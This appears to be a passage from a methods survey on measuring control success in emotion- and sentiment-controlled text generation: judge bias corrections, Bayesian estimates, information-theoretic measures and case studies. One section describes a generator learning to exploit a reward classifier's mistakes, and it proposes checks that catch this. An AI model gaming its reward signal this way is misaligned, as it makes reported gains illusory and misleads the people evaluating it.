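Let p be the true control success. The true positive rate, tpr, is the share of successful outputs that the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate, fpr, is the share of failed outputs that it accepts. Accepted successes make up tpr · p of all outputs, and accepted failures make up fpr · (1 − p). The measured rate m is their sum:

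m = tpr · p + fpr · (1 − p)

Subtracting p gives the bias:

m − p = fpr · (1 − p) − (1 − tpr) · p

False acceptances raise the measured rate and false rejections lower it. They cancel only when the true rate p equals fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr), where tpr and fpr are the judge's true and false positive rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which tpr is 0.9 and fpr is 0.3, so the errors cancel at a true rate of 75%. The measured rate is too high for generators with a true rate below 75% and too low for those above it. Judging more outputs makes the measured rate more precise but does not change the bias.

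Anyone who knows tpr and fpr can solve the equation for p:

p = (m − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

With the same classifier, a measured rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges. Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results.

The correction works only if the classifier accepts successes more often than failures, and it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. In this example, an error of 3 percentage points in m becomes an error of 5 points in p. If tpr − fpr were only 0.1, the same error in m would become an error of 30 points in p.

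With K labels, a matrix M takes the place of the two error rates. Each entry is the probability that the evaluator detects label a in a text where readers see label b. Here is an invented example with three emotions:

| | Readers see anger | Readers see sadness | Readers see surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator detects anger | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Evaluator detects sadness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Evaluator detects surprise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

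Suppose the experimenter requests anger, and readers would find anger in 60% of the outputs, sadness in 30% and surprise in 10%. The evaluator will detect anger in 0.8 · 60 + 0.2 · 30 + 0.0 · 10 = 54% of them. By the same calculation, it will detect sadness in 28% and surprise in 18%. If t lists the shares that readers would see and d the shares that the evaluator detects, then

d = M · t, and therefore t = M⁻¹ · d.

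The entry of t for the requested label is that label's corrected control success. Repeating the calculation for each requested label and averaging the results gives the overall figure.

This method takes many human labels, because a K × K matrix contains K · (K − 1) independent error rates, which is 30 for six emotions and 4,032 for 64 emojis. Lee and colleagues tried it in a simulation with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human labels. For a category that truly had 250 items, the average estimate improved from 312 to 265. For one of the two rarest categories, which had 50 items, the average estimate went from 43 to 57, which is just as far off. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming a simpler pattern of errors.

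### A test with 30,000 stories

Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, measured this bias in controlled generation. They had three language models write very short stories from a title and a requested sentiment. Each model wrote 10,000 stories, of which 3,500 were meant to be positive, 3,500 negative and 3,000 neutral.

Three evaluators then assigned a sentiment to every story: the language models Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5, and a small public classifier distilled from a larger model (trained to imitate its outputs). Two computational linguists also labelled 100 stories from each generator. They agreed on 257 of the 300 and settled the rest by discussion. The table shows the percentage of stories that matched the request according to each evaluator.

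| Generator | People (100 stories) | Distilled classifier | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.6 |

All nine automatic figures are below the human ones. Averaging several classifiers, as Lorandi and Belz did with three that also disagreed, can't remove errors in the same direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average of the three evaluators is 70.9%, still 16 points below the human figure.

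The human labels make it possible to correct GPT-5's figure for Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 87 stories that people considered successful, GPT-5 accepted 75 and rejected 12. It also rejected all 13 that people considered failures. This gives tpr = 75/87 = 0.862 and fpr = 0/13 = 0, so

p = (0.797 − 0) / (0.862 − 0) ≈ 0.92.

The corrected figure of about 92% is higher than the human figure of 87% because the 100 labelled stories were not perfectly representative. GPT-5 accepted 75% of them but 79.7% of the full set. Had it accepted 75% of the full set, the correction would have given exactly 87%. A gap of 4.7 points is unsurprising, since the share accepted in a random sample of 100 typically differs from the overall share by about 4 points. The corrected figure also depends on the estimate of tpr, which comes from only 87 stories. The data therefore don't show that 92% is closer to the truth than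 87%.

### Combining human and automatic judgments

Saaro and colleagues used a Bayesian method that combines the two sources of evidence. It describes each unknown rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that becomes narrower as the number of observations grows. For GPT-5's ratings of Llama-3.3-70B, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the human labels. With 87 successes and 13 failures, the distribution for p is Beta(88, 14). Each number is a count plus one, which amounts to treating all values of p as equally likely before seeing any labels.
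2. Describe the evaluator's error rates in the same way. The distribution for tpr is Beta(76, 13), from 75 acceptances and 12 rejections, and the one for fpr is Beta(1, 14).
3. Calculate how well each combination of p, tpr and fpr predicts the number of acceptances among the stories without human labels. Each of these stories has a probability of tpr · p + fpr · (1 − p) of being accepted.
4. Draw many combinations at random, favouring those that fit all the evidence. The values of p in these draws show which success rates are plausible.

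The published results imply a mean of about 89% for p, which is between the human figure and the corrected one. Saaro and colleagues compared two generators by repeatedly drawing a success rate for each from its distribution and counting how often the first generator's rate was higher.

GPT-5's thousands of ratings added surprisingly little information. Combined with 100 human labels, they gave a final distribution for Llama-3.3-70B about as narrow as one based on 204 human labels alone. The ratings therefore added about as much information as 104 more human labels, the most for any pair of generator and evaluator in the story test. The ratings determine m almost exactly, but converting m into p requires tpr and fpr, which are estimated from the same 100 human labels. Even a million ratings would not reduce the uncertainty about these two rates. In a simulation with 500 human labels, ratings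 of GPT-5's quality added about as much information as 480 more human labels.

Classify and count ignores this uncertainty, so it can give high confidence to a doubtful ranking. The distilled classifier accepted 6,351 stories from Llama-2-7B and 6,094 from Llama-3.3-70B. Treating its ratings as correct puts the probability that Llama-3.3-70B is the better generator at 0.00. The human labels alone put it at 0.85, and the Bayesian method puts it at 0.74.

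Correcting for tpr and fpr would not have changed this ranking. On the labelled stories, the classifier's tpr was almost the same for both generators (69.0% and 68.8%) and its fpr was zero, so the simple formula gives 92% for Llama-2-7B and 88% for Llama-3.3-70B. The Bayesian method favours Llama-3.3-70B because it also uses the number of stories people judged successful. The human preference is uncertain too, so the study clearly shows that the classifier's confidence was unjustified, but not which generator was better.

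Saaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model differences in success between labels. It uses a single p for all three sentiments, although the generators seemed to have more trouble with neutral stories. One story meant to be neutral describes a woman smiling over a jackpot that has ended her money worries. The evaluator's error rates may also vary with the label. Applying the method to each label separately would solve this, but 100 human labels spread over six emotions leave only about 17 per emotion.

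A judge's error rates can also differ between generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether answers to exam questions were correct. On biology questions, tpr − fpr for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 with answers from one model and 0.38 with answers from another. In one comparison, applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. Each generator therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, unless the experimenter has shown that the error rates are similar.

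If people are going to label outputs anyway, it may be better to use their labels directly. Lee and colleagues calculated when an automatic judge corrected by the simple formula gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at recognising successes and failures, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met their condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. The Bayesian method avoids choosing between the judge and the human labels because it uses the human labels both to estimate the success rate directly and to estimate the judge's errors.

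### When the generator has used the evaluator

A classifier used to train a generator or select its outputs will usually overestimate how often those outputs succeed. Suppose half of a generator's outputs show the requested emotion, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. If an experimenter generates 100 outputs and discards those the classifier rejects, 45 successes and 10 failures remain, so the true success rate rises from 50% to 45/55 = 82%. Scoring these 55 with the same classifier would give 100%, because it has already accepted them all. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would give 77%, and correcting for its error rates would turn this into 82%.

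Training can make the problem worse. A generator rewarded whenever the classifier accepts its output may learn to produce text that the classifier wrongly accepts. The false positive rate then rises during training, and an estimate made beforehand no longer applies. Ruan and Ling, Zhou and Wang, and Chai and colleagues all scored outputs with a classifier they had already used in training or selection.

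A separate classifier helps, but it needs to be as independent as possible. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) steered language models with one classifier and scored them with another, trained on separate examples. But the second classifier had the same design, and they had also used it to help choose the layer at which to steer.

Oozeer and colleagues then compared the classifier's results with those of a language-model judge in the 15 cases where the classifier showed the largest differences between two steering methods. The judge chose the same method as the classifier in 10 of them. Oozeer and colleagues take this as support for the classifier, but random choices would agree with it in at least 10 of 15 cases about 15% of the time.

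A better check is to have people label outputs generated before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the classifier's false positive rate is much higher after training, the generator has learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Scoring both sets with an evaluator that wasn't used for training, selection or tuning also helps. If the gain is large according to the original classifier but not the new one, it is probably not real.

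### When the output names the emotion

An output can also pass an evaluation by naming the requested emotion without expressing it. "You must be so angry" contains the word "angry", but the tone is sympathetic. A classifier that relies on typical words may classify it as an angry reply. Results from Inoshita and colleagues suggest that language-model judges also recognise emotions better when such words are present.

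Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger contrast "The kid is happy", which states the emotion, with "Their dog died", which leaves readers to infer it. Readers might reasonably accept both as expressing the requested emotion, so the experimenter should decide before the test whether a plain statement counts and whether the emotion has to be the speaker's own.

One way to check for this problem is to count how often each emotion's name and close synonyms appear in the outputs for each label. The experimenter can then replace these words with a neutral placeholder and score the outputs again. Any replacement can damage a text, so a second copy with the same number of other words replaced serves as a comparison. If the score falls much more for the first copy, it depends heavily on the emotion words.

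Forbidding these words in the prompt, as Alsadhan does, tests whether the generator can express an emotion indirectly. But it also changes the task, so the result doesn't show how much the original outputs relied on naming the emotion.

The evaluator needs to be tested separately on sentences that name an emotion without expressing it, such as "The form has a box for anger". If it classifies many of these as expressing the emotion, its false positive rate will be especially high for generators that tend to repeat the label in their output.

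## Telling control from mere variety

A high diversity score on the texts from a label-swap test does not by itself show that the labels control the output, because scores such as distinct-n rise when texts differ for any reason. Sampling at a higher temperature, for example, makes improbable words more likely, which makes the output more diverse whether or not the generator uses the label.

A label can also transform the output without changing its diversity. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared ways of making a language model continue a prompt with positive or negative sentiment. Their method, DExperts, steers the early language model GPT-2 with two other models, one fine-tuned on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. For positive text, it favours words that are more probable under the first model than under the second.

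The next table shows results for neutral prompts, from which GPT-2 alone had written 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25. PPLM is Dathathri and colleagues' classifier guidance method, and GeDi reweights words using a smaller model trained with labels. The first two numeric columns show the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged positive.

| System | Positive requested | Negative requested | Difference | Distinct-1 (positive / negative requested) |
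|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 37.6 | 24.2 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| DExperts, one review model | 60.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 8.7 | 77.3 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| DExperts, both review models | 94.5 | 3.8 | 90.7 | 0.56 / 0.60 |

Changing the request moved the share of positive text by 91 points with the full version of DExperts, although distinct-1 stayed close to that of unsteered GPT-2. The reduced version had the most diverse output in the table, but changing the request moved the share by only 27 points.

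### The requested-by-detected table

A test of control has to compare the outputs with the requests. The requested-by-detected table shows this comparison, with one row for each requested label and one column for each label the evaluator detects. In this invented example, the experimenter requested each of four emotions 100 times.

| Requested | Anger detected | Sadness detected | Joy detected | Surprise detected |
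|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Sadness | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Joy | 0 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Surprise | 5 | 50 | 15 | 30 |

The hit rate for a label is how often the evaluator detects the label when the experimenter requested it. The false-alarm rate is how often the evaluator detects the label when the experimenter requested a different one. For sadness, the hit rate is 85/100 = 85% and the false-alarm rate is (25 + 20 + 50)/300 = 31.7%.

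| Label | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| Sadness | 85 | 31.7 | 53.3 |
| Joy | 75 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| Surprise | 30 | 6.7 | 23.3 |

Sadness has the highest hit rate, but this generator also writes many sad replies when another label is requested. Requesting sadness therefore raises the share of sad replies by 53 points, slightly less than the 57-point rise in angry replies when anger is requested.

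If the requested label has no effect on a generator's output, the two rates differ only by chance, whatever errors the evaluator makes. A negative difference means requesting a label makes it less common.

If the evaluator always picks exactly one of K labels and the experimenter requests each label equally often, the mean of the differences is (K · a − 1)/(K − 1), where a is the overall accuracy. Here it is (4 · 0.625 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Because this mean is only the accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect control is 1, the differences are useful mainly for comparing labels.

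### Measuring responsiveness in bits

Suppose there are 400 replies to one message, 100 for each of the four emotions. Three invented generators return exactly these replies but match them to the requests differently. The middle columns show which emotion each request produces.

| Generator | Anger | Sadness | Joy | Surprise | Control success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied but label-blind | Equal mix | Equal mix | Equal mix | Equal mix | 25% | 0 bits |
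| Consistently wrong | Sadness | Joy | Surprise | Anger | 0% | 2 bits |
| Controlled | Anger | Sadness | Joy | Surprise | 100% | 2 bits |

Distinct-n over the full set is identical for all three generators because they produce the same texts. Control success differs between them, but it ranks the consistently wrong generator below the label-blind one, even though the wrong generator's output depends on the requested label.

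The last column is the mutual information between label and output, which measures how much a reader could learn about the request from the reply:

I(C; Y | X) = H(C | X) − H(C | X, Y)

This is the formula used earlier for the benefit of labels in training, applied here to the generator's own outputs. H(C | X) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the output. In a full label swap with K labels, every label is equally likely for every input, so this uncertainty is log₂ K, or 2 bits for four emotions and 6 bits for 64 emojis.

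H(C | X, Y) is the uncertainty about the requested label that remains after reading the output. For the label-blind generator, all 2 bits remain, so the information is zero. For the other two, the output reveals the requested label with certainty, although with the wrong generator the reader has to know which label each kind of output stands for.

Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, used mutual information in training to improve dialogue generators with latent variables. A latent variable has no prescribed meaning, so any consistent effect on the text may be good enough. With an emotion label, control requires the text to express the emotion the label names, as well as carry information about the label.

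### Estimating the information

An experimenter who can read the generator's token probabilities can estimate the information without a classifier. For each output y, they calculate its probability under every label. Since the labels are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x, y) = p(y | x, c) / [p(y | x, 1) + p(y | x, 2) + … + p(y | x, K)].

The information is log₂ K plus the average of log₂ p(c | x, y), where c is the requested label. The calculation must use the same temperature and other sampling settings that generated the text.

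When these probabilities are unavailable, a classifier can provide a lower bound. Let r(c | x, y) be the probability it assigns to label c after receiving the input and the output. Then

I(C; Y | X) ≥ log₂ K + average of log₂ r(c | x, y).

David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced this bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003). It holds because incorrect probabilities can only raise the average of −log₂ r above the true remaining uncertainty. The increase is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the classifier's, which is never negative.

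For example, suppose there are four equally likely labels. If a classifier always gives the requested label a probability of 1/2, the generated text carries at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the label. If the classifier always gives the requested label a probability of 1/4, the bound is zero.

The experimenter should train the classifier to predict the requested label from the generator's own outputs, using the outputs for some inputs for training and the outputs for other inputs to calculate the bound. An ordinary emotion classifier would fail on a generator that consistently gives sad replies to requests for anger, because it would assign a low probability to anger. A classifier trained on the generator's outputs could learn that sad replies go with requests for anger.

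Accuracy alone gives a simpler bound, known as Fano's inequality:

I(C; Y | X) ≥ log₂ K − h(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(K − 1)

Here h(a) = −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. The bound is 2 bits for the controlled generator and 0 for the label-blind one. For the consistently wrong generator, it is 0.42 bits, well below the true value of 2 bits.

The requested-by-detected table preserves more information than accuracy alone, because it shows which wrong emotion appeared. For the 400 invented outputs above, accuracy gives 0.45 bits and the full table gives 0.59.

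Information calculated from detected labels still understates the true value, for three reasons:

- The evaluator makes mistakes. If it identifies four emotions correctly 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, a perfectly controlled generator will appear to have 0.96 bits instead of 2.
- The evaluator reports only the attribute. If a label affects length or punctuation, that part of its effect is lost.
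- One table for all inputs can hide opposite effects. If a generator confuses anger with sadness for half the inputs and gets both right for the rest, the combined table will show no difference between the two requests.

Small samples have the opposite effect, because random differences between the cells of the table also add to the calculated information. With 64 emojis and 100 outputs for each, a generator that ignores the label and spreads its outputs evenly over the emojis would appear to have about half a bit of information. Shuffling the requested labels and repeating the calculation shows how large this error is.

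### A test without an attribute classifier

A permutation test can detect an effect of the label without identifying any emotion. It checks whether outputs written under different labels differ more than repeated samples under the same label.

1. For each input, generate several outputs under every label, with a new random seed each time.
2. Measure the distance between every two outputs for the same input, such as the share of their words that they don't have in common.
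3. Subtract the mean distance between outputs with the same label from the mean distance between outputs with different labels, and average the result over the inputs.
4. Shuffle the labels among the outputs for each input and repeat step 3. Do this many times, for example 9,999.
5. If b of the B shuffled results are at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the label has no effect, all outputs for an input come from the same distribution, and the real assignment of labels is no more likely than any shuffled one. A small p-value is therefore evidence of an effect. This is true for any distance measure, although a poor one makes real effects harder to detect.

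Suppose each input has three outputs under each of two labels. For one input, there are 10 ways to split the six outputs into two groups of three, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 1/10. With three inputs, there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations of splits, and perfect separation on all three gives a p-value of 1/1,000.

The distance measure also determines which effects the test can detect. Many experimenters represent each text as an embedding and use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. When embeddings are scaled to length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between them, so the result of step 3 depends only on how far apart the labels' average embeddings are. The test would miss a label that made replies more extreme in both directions without moving the average. Unsquared Euclidean distance can detect such a change.

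The test can't show whether the change goes in the requested direction. The controlled generator and the consistently wrong one would both pass, and so would one that only wrote longer replies when asked for anger. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, since even a trivial difference will produce a small p-value if there are enough outputs. A large p-value may mean that the label has no effect, that there were too few outputs, or that the distance measure didn't detect the change.

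### Twelve systems on the same data

Lorandi and Belz compared 12 systems on both control and diversity. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers for systems with public code and trained models, and added two common baselines and two instruction-following models. All 12 date from 2019 to 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The four prompt collections contained 7,231 items in total. With few exceptions, Lorandi and Belz ran every system on all of them with three random seeds, requesting each label the system supported. They scored control of sentiment and topic by averaging over three classifiers, without human judgments.

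Nine systems could control sentiment. Chance is 50%, and all figures in the table are percentages.

| System | How the request reaches the text | Distinct-1 | Control, by classifier | Control, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Learned prefix | 7.7 | 92.3–92.8 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | Learned prefix | 9.5 | 89.1–92.9 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | Reweighted words | 10.1 | 81.0–97.6 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Instruction | 5.2 | 89.3–92.3 | 90.7 |
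| Falcon 40B | Instruction | 5.1 | 79.7–79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | Adjusted activations | 5.7 | 73.3–74.8 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | Learned changes to word scores | 7.9 | 62.6–65.0 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | Reweighted words | 5.6 | 60.8–61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | Reweighted words | 13.2 | 50.3–50.5 | 50.4 |

DExperts had the highest distinct-1 and chance-level control. Llama 2 and CAT-PAW had nearly the same distinct-1, but their control differed by 30 points.

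The high distinct-1 for DExperts may come partly from the set-up. DExperts could write at most 20 tokens per output, while most other systems could write 50 to 100, and distinct-n falls as text gets longer. Lorandi and Belz also calculated distinct-n separately for each requested label and averaged the results. This can favour a generator that ignores the label, because such a generator writes both positive and negative texts under each request, and these probably share fewer words than texts of one sentiment.

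The amount of text can greatly affect distinct-1. BOLT scored 7.9% in the sentiment test but 40.5% when it had to include given keywords. Keyword control was so slow that Lorandi and Belz ran it on only 35 prompts, and the smaller amount of text probably explains much of the increase.

The choice of classifier mattered most for GeDi. It scored highest under two classifiers, with 95.0% and 97.6%, but under the third it scored 81.0% and Prior CTG scored highest. In a separate check on Yelp reviews, the third classifier apparently missed about 27% of the positive ones. It may therefore also have missed many of GeDi's successful positive texts, but only human labels could show whether it did.

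The disagreement matters less for measuring responsiveness. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 81.0% implies that GeDi's outputs contain at least 0.30 bits about the request, and 97.6% implies at least 0.84. Both are lower bounds on the same quantity, so the higher one is closer to the true value.

Lorandi and Belz also found that adding two examples to the instructions reduced control from 90.7% to 82.1% for Llama 2 and from 79.8% to 65.8% for Falcon. They conclude that examples don't help with this task, but their examples were poor. In 5,035 of the 7,231 prompts, neither example showed the model what the label means, because the "positive" one was a dry sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior and the "negative" one gave the size of a test version of a sail.

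Lorandi and Belz tested topic control with four topics, so chance is 25%. Prior CTG reached 84.3% and GeDi 84.0%. PPLM (72.1%) and CAT-PAW (62.0%) had no counterpart for three of the topics, so their scores appear to cover only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system. If so, there were no requests for other topics, which means a false-alarm rate can't be calculated, and a generator that always wrote about technology would have scored 100%.

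When five systems had to control sentiment and topic together, averaging the two success rates overstated how often they got both right. Prior CTG, for example, averaged 75.2% but got both right in only 53.9% of its outputs.

### Two systems at chance

On the neutral prompts from its original evaluation, DExperts scored 50.5% in the new comparison and 95.4% in the published results. A generator whose output doesn't depend on the label, such as unsteered GPT-2, would score 50%. The new score is based on 30,000 texts, so its standard error is about 0.3 points, and the label had at most a very weak effect.

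One setting could explain the result. At each step, DExperts calculates the probabilities of the next word as

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z contains GPT-2's scores for the possible words, z⁺ and z⁻ contain those of the positive and negative review models, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength and direction of steering. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. The instructions published with their code, *DExperts*, also use 3.2 and explain that negative steering requires a value below zero.

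The appendix to Lorandi and Belz's comparison lists α = 0.0, which gives the review models no influence and makes the system plain GPT-2. Lorandi and Belz don't comment on the setting, and it may be a default that they replaced in the actual runs, but it fits the score very well.

Other evidence suggests that the method itself works. Liu and colleagues report that human raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2 and three other systems on sentiment in 62–78% of comparisons when the task was to continue positive prompts negatively. *Air-Decoding* (2023) includes sentiment-controlled texts from DExperts and GeDi that repeat attribute words, which suggests that these methods steer too much rather than not at all. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) lists sentiment scores for DExperts, but it copies them from Liu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence.

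Multi CTG, which combines a learned representation of each requested attribute into one prefix, also scored at chance. Its outputs had the right sentiment 50.1% of the time, the right topic 24.9% and both 12.5%, where chance is 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Its distinct-1 was 0.5%, compared with 3.5% for Prior CTG on the same task, so this time the text was also very repetitive.

The same researchers had obtained good results from Multi CTG in an earlier study, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024). They ran the original code on 35 prompts, five times for each combination of labels, and scored the outputs with the original classifiers. Multi CTG reached 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic, close to the published 86.7% and 84.8%. All pairwise rankings of the systems they reran also stayed the same.

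The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The larger comparison includes the 35 prompts from the earlier study, but they make up only 0.5% of it. If Multi CTG had again reached 84.9% on those prompts and 50% on the rest, its overall sentiment score would have been less than 0.2 points above 50%. The other prompts could therefore explain its low score, although Prior CTG, a related system, had the right sentiment in 85.5% of its outputs on the full set.

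In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) also got Multi CTG to work. They trained it on four collections of reviews and measured an average accuracy of 85.5%, but only 50–56% on combinations of attributes they had withheld from training. The method can therefore lose much of its control in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't generally ignore its labels.

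A chance score shows only that the evaluator detected no overall effect of the label in that run. The method may have failed, the experimenter may have left the control switched off, or a script may have paired the outputs with the wrong labels. Opposite effects on different inputs can also cancel out. The outputs may also be nonsense, as in the study by Bing and Shao.

Lorandi and Belz have published their generated texts, and a good first step would be to compare the DExperts texts for the two requests. If the two sets had been identical, each classifier would have scored exactly 50%, because its label for each text would have matched one of the two requests. The scores were between 50.3% and 50.5%, so at least some of the texts probably differed.

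A permutation test could show whether outputs generated under different labels differ more than repeated samples under one label. The three outputs per label for each prompt are enough for this test. If it showed no difference across thousands of prompts, the requested label probably never reached the generator. If it showed a difference, the requested label changed something that the sentiment classifiers missed.

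The next step would be to rerun a few of the original prompts with α set to 3.2 and −3.2. If control returned, the setting would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be in the code, the model files or the scoring.

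## Scoring each label separately

The average score over all requests can be high even if one label never works. In this invented example, an experimenter sends a generator 1,000 requests in the same proportions as its training data: 90% joy, 9% sadness and 1% fear. The evaluator makes no mistakes.

| Requested | Requests | Joy detected | Sadness detected | Fear detected | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
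| Joy | 900 | 855 | 45 | 0 | 95 |
| Sadness | 90 | 18 | 72 | 0 | 80 |
| Fear | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The micro average is the mean over all test items, which is (855 + 72 + 0)/1,000 = 92.7%. Fear hardly affects it. If all ten requests for fear had succeeded, the micro average would have been 93.7%.

The macro average is the unweighted mean of the per-label scores, (95 + 80 + 0)/3 = 58.3%. This low average indicates a problem, but it would be the same if each of the three labels worked 58.3% of the time.

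The worst-label score is the lowest per-label score, here 0%. It suits applications where every label must work, but it doesn't show how many other labels fail. It is also too pessimistic when there are many labels and few outputs for each. If 64 labels all had a true success rate of 50% and the test included 100 outputs per label, the lowest score would typically be about 38% by chance.

Only the full table shows what the generator produces when it misses the requested emotion. Nine of the ten requests for fear produced sad replies, while requests for joy rarely did. The label "fear" therefore has an effect, but it works as a second label for sadness. If nearly all the replies to requests for fear had been joyful, the label might have had no effect.

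In a full label swap, the micro and macro averages are the same because the experimenter requests every label equally often. Both can still hide a failure when there are many labels. If one label out of 64 never works, the average drops by at most 1.6 percentage points.

### The MojiTalk experiment

MojiTalk, an emoji-controlled reply generator, is a useful historical case because it had many labels and Zhou and Wang tested each one separately. They collected Twitter conversations from three days in August 2017 in which the reply contained at least one of 64 common emojis. They labeled each reply with the emoji that occurred most often in it. In a tie, they chose the emoji that was rarest in the whole collection, assuming that it better represented what the writer meant. They used 596,959 conversations for training and 32,600 for testing.

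They compared three models:

- **Plain encoder-decoder.** An encoder network turns the tweet into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes the reply from these numbers and the emoji's embedding.
- **Conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE).** This model adds a latent variable z, because the same tweet and emoji can have many suitable replies. During training, a recognition network sees the human reply and encodes information about it in z, which helps the decoder to reconstruct the reply. A prior network learns to predict z from the tweet and emoji alone. At test time there is no human reply to look at, so z comes from the prior network.
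- **Reinforced CVAE.** This is the same model with a reward from an emoji classifier.

With x for the tweet, c for the emoji and y for the reply, the CVAE's training minimises

KL(q(z | x, y, c) ‖ p(z | x, c)) − E[log p(y | x, c, z)].

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recognition network's distribution q and the prior network's distribution p. It is small when the prior network predicts z well. The second term is small when the decoder gives the human reply a high probability.

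For the reinforced version, Zhou and Wang first trained the classifier on the same conversations. The classifier then computes the probability of the requested emoji twice, once from the generated reply and once from the human reply. If the generated reply gets the higher probability, training makes its words more likely, and if it gets the lower one, training makes them less likely. This adjustment is zero when the classifier ranks the requested emoji first, half strength when it ranks second to fifth, and full strength when it ranks lower. A reward on its own can push a model into generic replies, so Zhou and Wang combined it with the CVAE's usual training objective.

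The next table shows the test results. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of replies for which the classifier ranks the requested emoji first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which it ranks the emoji among the first five. The last three columns are type-token ratios for single words, word pairs and word triples.

| Source of replies | Top-1 | Top-5 | Words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
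| Plain encoder-decoder | 33.9 | 58.1 | 0.0061 | 0.0199 | 0.0362 |
| CVAE | 41.4 | 75.1 | 0.0191 | 0.131 | 0.365 |
| Reinforced CVAE | 42.1 | 77.3 | 0.0160 | 0.118 | 0.337 |
| People | 32.1 | 57.8 | 0.0353 | 0.370 | 0.757 |

The CVAE was both more accurate and much more varied than the plain model. The reward then raised accuracy slightly and reduced variety.

Zhou and Wang also had five people judge which reply in each of 100 pairs fitted the emoji better. The judges chose the CVAE's reply in 48.4% of judgments and the plain model's in 26.2%. The reinforced version did slightly better, with 50.0% against 19.6%. The remaining judgments were ties.

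Better control didn't make the replies better overall. When judges chose which reply answered the tweet better, the CVAE won 42.4% of the comparisons and lost 43.0%, and the reinforced version won 40.6% and lost 39.6%. Zhou and Wang observe that the CVAE's replies are sometimes so varied that they no longer suit the tweet.

### What the per-emoji results can show

The accuracies in the table are micro averages, so they mostly reflect the common emojis. In a separate test of control, Zhou and Wang generated 64 replies to each of the 30,299 different tweets in the test set, one for each emoji, for a total of about 1.94 million replies per model. They then calculated top-5 accuracy for each emoji and plotted it for the 32 most frequent.

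The CVAE beat the plain model on every plotted emoji, and the reward helped the less common ones more. This pattern makes sense, because the reward has its full effect only when the requested emoji falls outside the top five. But the chart covers only the 32 most frequent emojis and leaves out the rarer half, where failure is most likely.

The classifier is a bigger problem than random variation. With 30,299 replies per emoji, the margin of error is less than 0.6 points, but the classifier ranked the true emoji first for only 32.1% of human replies. Zhou and Wang acknowledge that its accuracy may be lower for rarer emojis. A low score could therefore mean that the generator failed to express the emoji or that the classifier failed to recognise it.

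All three models also scored higher than people, so the generated text was easier to classify than human text. A model can score higher without expressing emojis better than people do, because it can repeat the phrases most typical of each emoji, while a person's reply may give little hint of the emoji that went with it. The plain model beat the human score even though its replies were highly repetitive, and all its published samples begin with "i'm".

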